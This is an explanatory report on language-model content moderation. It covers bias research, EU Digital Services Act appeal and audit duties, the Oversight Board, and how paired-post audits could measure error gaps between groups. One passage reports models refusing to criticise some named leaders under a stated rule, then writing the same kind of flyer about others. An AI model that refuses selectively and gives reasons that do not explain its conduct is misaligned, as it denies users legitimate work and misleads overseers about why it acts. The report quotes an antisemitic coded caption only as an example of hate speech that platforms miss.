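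Larooij and Törnberg found the same general patterns with two other models, which makes their result somewhat more credible. They present it as a starting point for research, not a definitive conclusion. Their earlier review, *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025), criticises social media simulations whose creators mainly check whether the agents' posts superficially resemble real ones.

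Some simulations match human behaviour. In *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026), 13,835 agents engaged more with verified news when researchers added more of it to their feeds, as people did in a comparable study. But the direction of that effect is easy to guess. It is harder to predict whether a wrongly moderated person will speak again, which may depend on fears about work, family or safety that an agent does not have.

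### The case for using models anyway

Public debate would not necessarily be fairer without models, because people also make biased decisions. The research on labels for African American English showed this. Moderation that includes people also misses unsafe posts. Majumdar and colleagues examined 1,000 Bluesky posts that resembled moderated ones but had escaped the network's mix of software and human moderators, and judged 35 percent of them unsafe. Gemini 3.5 caught 87 percent of these unsafe posts, and 80 percent of its flags were correct.

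None of the models in the main comparison flagged any posts in a separate set of 1,000 from verified news outlets, universities and similar organisations. This is reassuring about ordinary announcements, but such organisations seldom use dialect or reclaimed slurs. The study did not compare the error rates of models and human moderators for different groups of users, so it does not settle whether replacing people with models makes moderation fairer.

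A model can also easily give a reason for every decision. When Majumdar and colleagues asked two models to cite the rules they had applied, the models cited similar rules when they agreed on a label and quite different ones when they disagreed. An author who knows which rule a moderator applied can contest that specific point. But the Oversight Board warns that a model's stated reasons do not reliably explain what caused its answer. For example, some models declined to write a flyer criticising Xi Jinping or Mohammed bin Salman on the grounds that they did not criticise named leaders, then wrote the same kind of flyer about Donald Trump or King Charles III.

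Longer explanations do not always help either. Zhou and colleagues found that longer removal explanations on Reddit were associated with more repeat violations, especially when content was removed for being harmful or low quality.

The strongest case for using models is that they could help people who now take no part in public debate to join it. Enríquez and colleagues point out that public meetings favour those with time and confidence over shift workers, working parents and people who do not speak the main language well. Citizens' assemblies usually have only 50 to 200 members. Models can translate contributions as people make them, simplify technical language and summarise thousands of comments, and the cost of running a model of a given quality has fallen roughly tenfold a year. Their summaries can underrepresent minority views, but Lazar and Manuali note that officials' own reading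 of consultations is probably incomplete and biased too, because people cannot reliably process so much text.

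## Rules, audits and appeals for automated moderation

A company can test its moderation model for skew without publishing the results, so what outsiders learn depends on what it must publish and whom it must give access. The European Union has laws on both. Meta created the Oversight Board to review its decisions, and civil society groups have proposed further checks. These checks can correct a single wrong decision, but they are much less likely to reveal that a model makes more mistakes about one group than another.

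### One wrongly removed post under EU law

The Council of the European Union (2022) and the European Parliament adopted the Digital Services Act (DSA), which sets out the duties that online services in the EU have to their users. Its strictest duties apply to very large platforms (those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU), such as Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X. The consolidated German text, the European Union's *Verordnung (EU) 2022/2065* (2022), lists only two corrections, the latest from November 2025.

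Suppose a woman in Lyon posts a joke on Facebook about the accent of her own immigrant community, and a language model wrongly removes it as hateful conduct. Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires Facebook to give her a statement of reasons by the time it removes the post. The statement must name the rule, explain why Facebook thinks the post broke it, and disclose whether software found the post or helped make the decision. Facebook would have to give her the same statement if it had only shown the post to fewer people. It does not have to tell her which model it used or how close the post's score was to the threshold.

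Facebook also sends a copy of the statement, without personal data, to a public database that the European Commission runs. The statement need not include the post itself, so people who search the database often cannot judge whether a removal was right.

Article 20 gives her at least six months to complain to Facebook free of charge. Qualified staff must supervise the decision on her complaint, and Facebook may not make it "solely on the basis of automated means". An article on the legal site Verfassungsblog (2024) argues that this wording allows staff to oversee the process without examining every complaint, so she may not have a right to a human reviewer.

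In a complaint, the author could tell Facebook that she belongs to the group she is joking about, a fact the model lacked. Until now she may have had no way to do so. The Commission preliminarily found in October 2025 that appeals on Facebook and Instagram did not appear to let users add explanations or evidence, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*. Meta has since agreed to add a text box and let users attach up to three files, according to The Brussels Times' *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (2026).

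If Facebook rejects a user's complaint about a removed post, Article 21 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets the user take it to an independent dispute body at little or no cost. The body normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in very complex cases, and Facebook pays the fees if the user wins. The body cannot force Facebook to restore the post, but the user can go to court at any stage.

If her appeal succeeds, Facebook restores only that post. Articles 17, 20 and 21 do not require Facebook to change the model, which could remove her cousin's version of the same joke the next day.

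### Which figures platforms have to break down

Noticing a pattern in such removals depends on the statistics that platforms publish. The table shows what the Act requires very large platforms to report every six months.

| What the platform reports | Breakdown the Act requires |
|---|---|
| Posts and accounts it restricted on its own initiative | Type of violation, how it found them, type of restriction |
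| Accuracy and possible error rate of its software (Articles 15 and 42) | Official language |
| Number and qualifications of its human moderators | Official language |
| Complaints, median time to decide them, decisions reversed | None by language or group |
| Cases before dispute bodies, their outcomes, median time | None by language or group |

Meta's European report for early 2025 listed reversed removals by language because the rule in the second row of the table requires it. Smaller platforms can publish a single overall error rate, and the smallest firms do not have to publish these reports.

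A breakdown by official language still leaves many groups out. Arabic is not an official language of any member state, so a platform can comply without reporting how often its software misjudges Arabic posts in Europe. The woman's joke was in French, so any error would count towards the French average. If 2 percent of French posts came from communities like hers and the model wrongly removed 10 percent of those, but only 2 percent of all others, the French error rate would be 2.16 percent, which would hide the fivefold difference between the groups.

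Median response times can hide delays in the same way. If 95 percent of complaints get an answer within a day and the other 5 percent, all in one small language, wait a month, the median is still no more than a day.

The Act also lets companies choose their own indicators of accuracy, although the Commission may issue reporting templates. Meta uses the share of automated removals that it later reversed, which depends partly on how many people complain.

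### Risk assessments, audits and researchers

Article 34 addresses skew more directly by requiring very large platforms to assess each year whether their services endanger freedom of expression, non-discrimination or civic discourse. They have to consider their moderation systems and any regional or linguistic differences. They also have to do an assessment before launching features likely to have a critical impact on these risks, which could well include replacing reviewers with a language model. Article 35 requires measures to reduce the risks, such as testing the software or assigning more moderators. But a company can discuss discrimination in its assessment without measuring error rates for any group.

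Independent auditors check compliance once a year under Article 37. The platform pays them, but the fee cannot depend on the result, and the same firm cannot audit a platform for more than ten years in a row. Auditors are entitled to all relevant data and can question staff. They give an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". After either of the last two, the platform has a month to adopt a plan for following their recommendations or explain why it will not.

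A positive audit opinion means that the platform met its obligations, but none of these articles sets a maximum error rate or a maximum gap between groups. A platform could report that its software is twice as accurate in German as in Maltese and still pass that part of the audit. Platforms have three months after receiving the audit report to publish it and the risk assessment. By then, a platform that changes models every few months may be using a different one.

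Outside researchers could measure skew themselves if they had the data. Article 40 lets them study whatever is publicly visible on a platform, which excludes removed posts. To see those posts and the scores the software gave them, researchers would have to apply to a national regulator for "vetted researcher" status. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, disclose their funding and show that they can protect the data. The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes to the request on grounds of security or trade secrets.

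### What the Commission has enforced

Several of the European Commission's recent cases concern access and procedure. In October 2025, it preliminarily found that TikTok and Meta had not given researchers adequate access even to public data (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). It also found X in breach of the Digital Services Act, and in July 2026 it accepted the company's plan to be more transparent and give researchers better access (European Commission, *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*, 2026).

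The European Commission's case about Meta's reporting and appeals ended with binding commitments on 30 November 2026. Meta has four months to implement them, so the new appeal form is due by the end of March 2027 (European Commission, *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*). The Commission had opened proceedings on 30 April 2024 (The Brussels Times, *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation*, 2026). The case took 31 months and secured a text box and a few other improvements. During that time, Meta began replacing its reviewers with language models.

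Stroebele Romero (2026) writes in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach* that Meta's commitments spared it a possible fine but do not solve problems such as unjustified account suspensions. A better appeal form helps people contest a suspension but does not make wrongful suspensions less common.

The European Commission has also challenged a risk assessment by Meta. *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) faults the company for not adequately assessing how features such as infinite scroll affect users' wellbeing. The Commission could use the same power to ask whether Meta has assessed its moderation models for discrimination, though none of the cases described here centred on that question.

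### The Oversight Board

When Meta announced its plan for language models in March 2026, the Oversight Board's co-chairs welcomed the prospect of fewer wrongful removals, better explanations and better moderation in neglected languages. But Aswad and colleagues warned that models still struggle with sarcasm, humour and coded language, and they were uneasy about models effectively deciding what people may say. They asked for regular audits of the models in real use, with people retraining the models on the results. They also urged Meta to publish its tests across cultures and conflict zones.

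On 1 October 2026 the Board opened a research project that is to produce guidance for the whole industry. It will draw on early, confidential access to Meta's new system. In the Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), the Board asks the public for comments on six subjects:

- how language models compare with older software and human reviewers
- which posts a system should send to people, and how
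- how models can take account of context without bias or invented facts
- how well they handle neglected languages, images, video and audio
- what users should learn about decisions, and how they should be able to appeal
- how to test and audit the systems

The Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* recommends continually evaluating how automated moderation performs for the users most at risk.

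The Board has confidential access to more than Meta publishes, but readers of its guidance may be unable to check the evidence behind it. The Board's usual work is also poorly suited to detecting skew. According to The Living Library, the Board has 21 members and hears only the appeals it expects to have the biggest lasting impact. A few cases can show that a model misreads a kind of joke, but not how often it does so or whom the errors affect most.

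The Board also depends on the company it reviews. In April 2026 Engadget reported that Meta's investment in the Board was dwindling. The Board had taken steps towards working with other companies, but Meta had so far declined to proceed, according to GigaLaw's *Meta's Oversight Board Considering Changes Based on AI*.

### Fewer wrongful removals or less abuse

Civil society groups agree that automated moderation needs human judgement and outside scrutiny, but they worry about different mistakes. York and McSherry, writing for the EFF, an American digital rights group, worry mainly that platforms remove legitimate speech. They want automation to help human moderators without replacing them, and they want people to decide every appeal promptly after hearing the user's explanation. They also want companies to regularly audit their own and their outside suppliers' software for bias, especially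 in neglected languages, marginalised communities and conflict zones. They oppose laws that force platforms to automate.

ECNL considers removing content a poor use of models. It proposes using them to sort simple cases, give moderators a second opinion, write clearer explanations, speed up appeals and look for systematic errors. This is compatible with EFF's demand if the model only prepares the appeal and a person decides it, but a reviewer who reads the model's opinion first may simply adopt it.

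CyberWell (2026), a non-profit that works against online antisemitism, told the Oversight Board about harmful content that platforms leave up. Its example is an AI-generated Instagram video of Hitler dancing in front of Auschwitz, captioned "- 6 million" and a juice-box emoji, which stands for Jews because "juice" sounds similar. CyberWell also points to hatred in comments, usernames and audio, and to inconsistent enforcement against accounts that have large followings and repeatedly spread hatred.

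A model that looks for hateful coded uses of a juice emoji will also flag posts about juice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 posts contain the emoji and 50 of them use it as code.

| Setting | Coded posts caught | Coded posts left up | Harmless posts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 25 of 50 | 25 | 10 of 950 |
| Strict | 40 of 50 | 10 | 48 of 950 |

Moving from the cautious setting to the strict one catches 15 more antisemitic posts and wrongly flags 38 more harmless ones. Whether that is worthwhile is a value judgment that depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, and the two kinds often harm different people. If the platform sends flagged posts to a reviewer instead of removing them, the strict setting wrongly removes far fewer posts, but the reviewer has to read 88 posts instead of 35.

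Regulators can also push platforms towards stricter moderation. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* concerns Meta's alleged failure to protect users from scam advertisements. A company facing such a case has a reason to remove more content, and at Facebook's scale it would probably use software to do so. EFF does not want the law to force platforms to automate removal.

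The two aims do not always conflict. A better model can reduce both kinds of mistake, and a neglected group can suffer from both at once. Digital Watch's *WS #219 Generative AI Llms in Content Moderation Rights Risks* summarises a discussion in which speakers described platforms removing too much Arabic content while leaving up hate speech in Hebrew, because the platforms lacked suitable software for Hebrew. Better software for each language would have helped Arabic speakers to post and protected the targets of the Hebrew posts.

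### Why human review can fail to correct a model

EFF, the Oversight Board and the DSA all rely on human review to some extent, but reviewers see only a fraction of a model's mistakes. Suppose a model wrongly removes 1,000 posts, 100 authors appeal and reviewers restore 60 posts. Even perfect reviewers would leave 900 posts down, because no one appealed those removals. Cutting the model's wrongful removals by a tenth would help as many people as perfect review, and none of them would have to appeal.

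Appeals can also add skew. Suppose a moderation system wrongly removes 1,000 posts from each of two groups, and 20 percent of the removals are appealed in one group but only 5 percent in the other. If reviewers grant 60 percent of appeals from both groups, they would restore 120 posts for the first and 30 for the second. A company that retrained its model on these corrections would have four times as many examples from the group that appeals more. The model could then improve faster for that group, widening the gap.

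Reviewers may also defer to the software. In the British tests of consultation tools, people agreed with a tool's themes more often when they started from its list than when they worked without it. A moderator who sees a joke labeled "hateful conduct, 0.93" similarly starts from the software's judgment. A moderator who handles 400 appeals in an eight-hour day also has only 72 seconds to review each one.

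Even careful reviewers disagree about whether a post breaks the rules. Meta's software flagged a video of a speech in Pakistan's parliament 45 times as possible incitement to violence, and two human reviewers reached opposite conclusions about it. Meta's experts decided that the video was permitted, and the Oversight Board agreed in 2024. Few posts get that much attention, so the outcome of an ordinary appeal may depend on who reviews it.

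A company can reduce reviewers' deference to the model by hiding its verdict from them, at least for a random sample of appeals. It can then compare their decisions with those of reviewers who see the verdict to measure the effect. To find mistakes that nobody appeals, it would also have to give reviewers a random sample of removed posts.

### An audit that could find skew

An adequate audit must measure both wrongful removals and missed violations, in each language and for each group that has reason to expect worse treatment. Wrongful removals are easier to measure. If software removes 4,000 posts in one language, and people who know the language find 50 mistakes in a random sample of 500 removals, the software has wrongly removed about 400 posts.

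Violations are rare, so a random sample of 500 posts from the 996,000 left up would probably contain almost none. The auditor can learn more from posts that scored just below the threshold. If there are 5,000 of these, and 100 of a random 500 break the rules, the software missed about 1,000 violations among them. The auditor also needs a large sample of low-scoring posts, since a model that cannot interpret the juice-box emoji may score the Auschwitz video close to zero.

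Platforms usually do not know which dialect or community a user belongs to, and many users would not want them to. An auditor can avoid this problem with paired posts, which have the same meaning and differ only in dialect or political target. Wang and Song's test sentences, which changed only the name of the group, worked in this way. In this invented example, a model judges 1,000 permitted posts, each in a standard version and a dialect version:

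| | Standard version flagged | Standard version left alone |
|---|---|---|
| Dialect version flagged | 30 | 60 |
| Dialect version left alone | 20 | 890 |

The model wrongly flags 9 percent of the dialect versions and 5 percent of the standard ones. The gap comes entirely from the 80 pairs that it judged differently. If b is the number of pairs in which it flagged only the dialect version, c the number in which it flagged only the standard version, and n the total number of pairs:

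gap = (b − c) / n = (60 − 20) / 1,000 = 4 percentage points

standard error ≈ √(b + c) / n = √80 / 1,000 ≈ 0.9 percentage points

A gap of more than four standard errors is very unlikely to be due to chance. But an auditor who makes 50 comparisons at the usual 5 percent level should expect two or three false alarms and repeat any surprising result with new pairs.

Speakers of the dialect have to write or check the pairs, or the test may measure how the model reacts to a caricature of it. For political targets, the auditor could take harsh but permitted sentences, such as "Republicans are ruining this country", and replace the party's name with another party's.

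Testing with paired posts misses some unequal effects. If a model wrongly removes every post containing a reclaimed slur, the groups that use such words lose more posts, even though the model treats identical text the same way. The audit therefore also needs real posts, which members of a group could donate with their removal notices. It should report how many people in each group appealed, how long they waited and how many won, along with an estimate of how many posts the platform wrongly removed.

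The company would have to repeat the tests whenever it changed the model, the policy text, the hidden instructions or the threshold. An annual audit under Article 37 could miss several such changes. The auditor should reuse some posts so that the results are comparable, and keep those posts secret so that the company cannot train the model on them.

### Consultations and simulated opinion

The Digital Services Act regulates online services, so it does not cover a ministry that summarises public comments with a language model or tests a policy on simulated citizens. A wheelchair user whose comment is left out of a summary of comments on a bus lane has no right under the Act to a statement of reasons or an appeal. The European Commission must hold public consultations before it issues guidelines on reducing risks under Article 35, but the article does not specify how to summarise the responses.

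A ministry could adopt similar safeguards voluntarily. It could disclose which model it used and for which steps, tell respondents which themes it assigned to their comments, and give them a few weeks to object before officials decide. For a simulation, it could publish the prompts and every version it ran, so that outsiders could check whether it had chosen the result it wanted.
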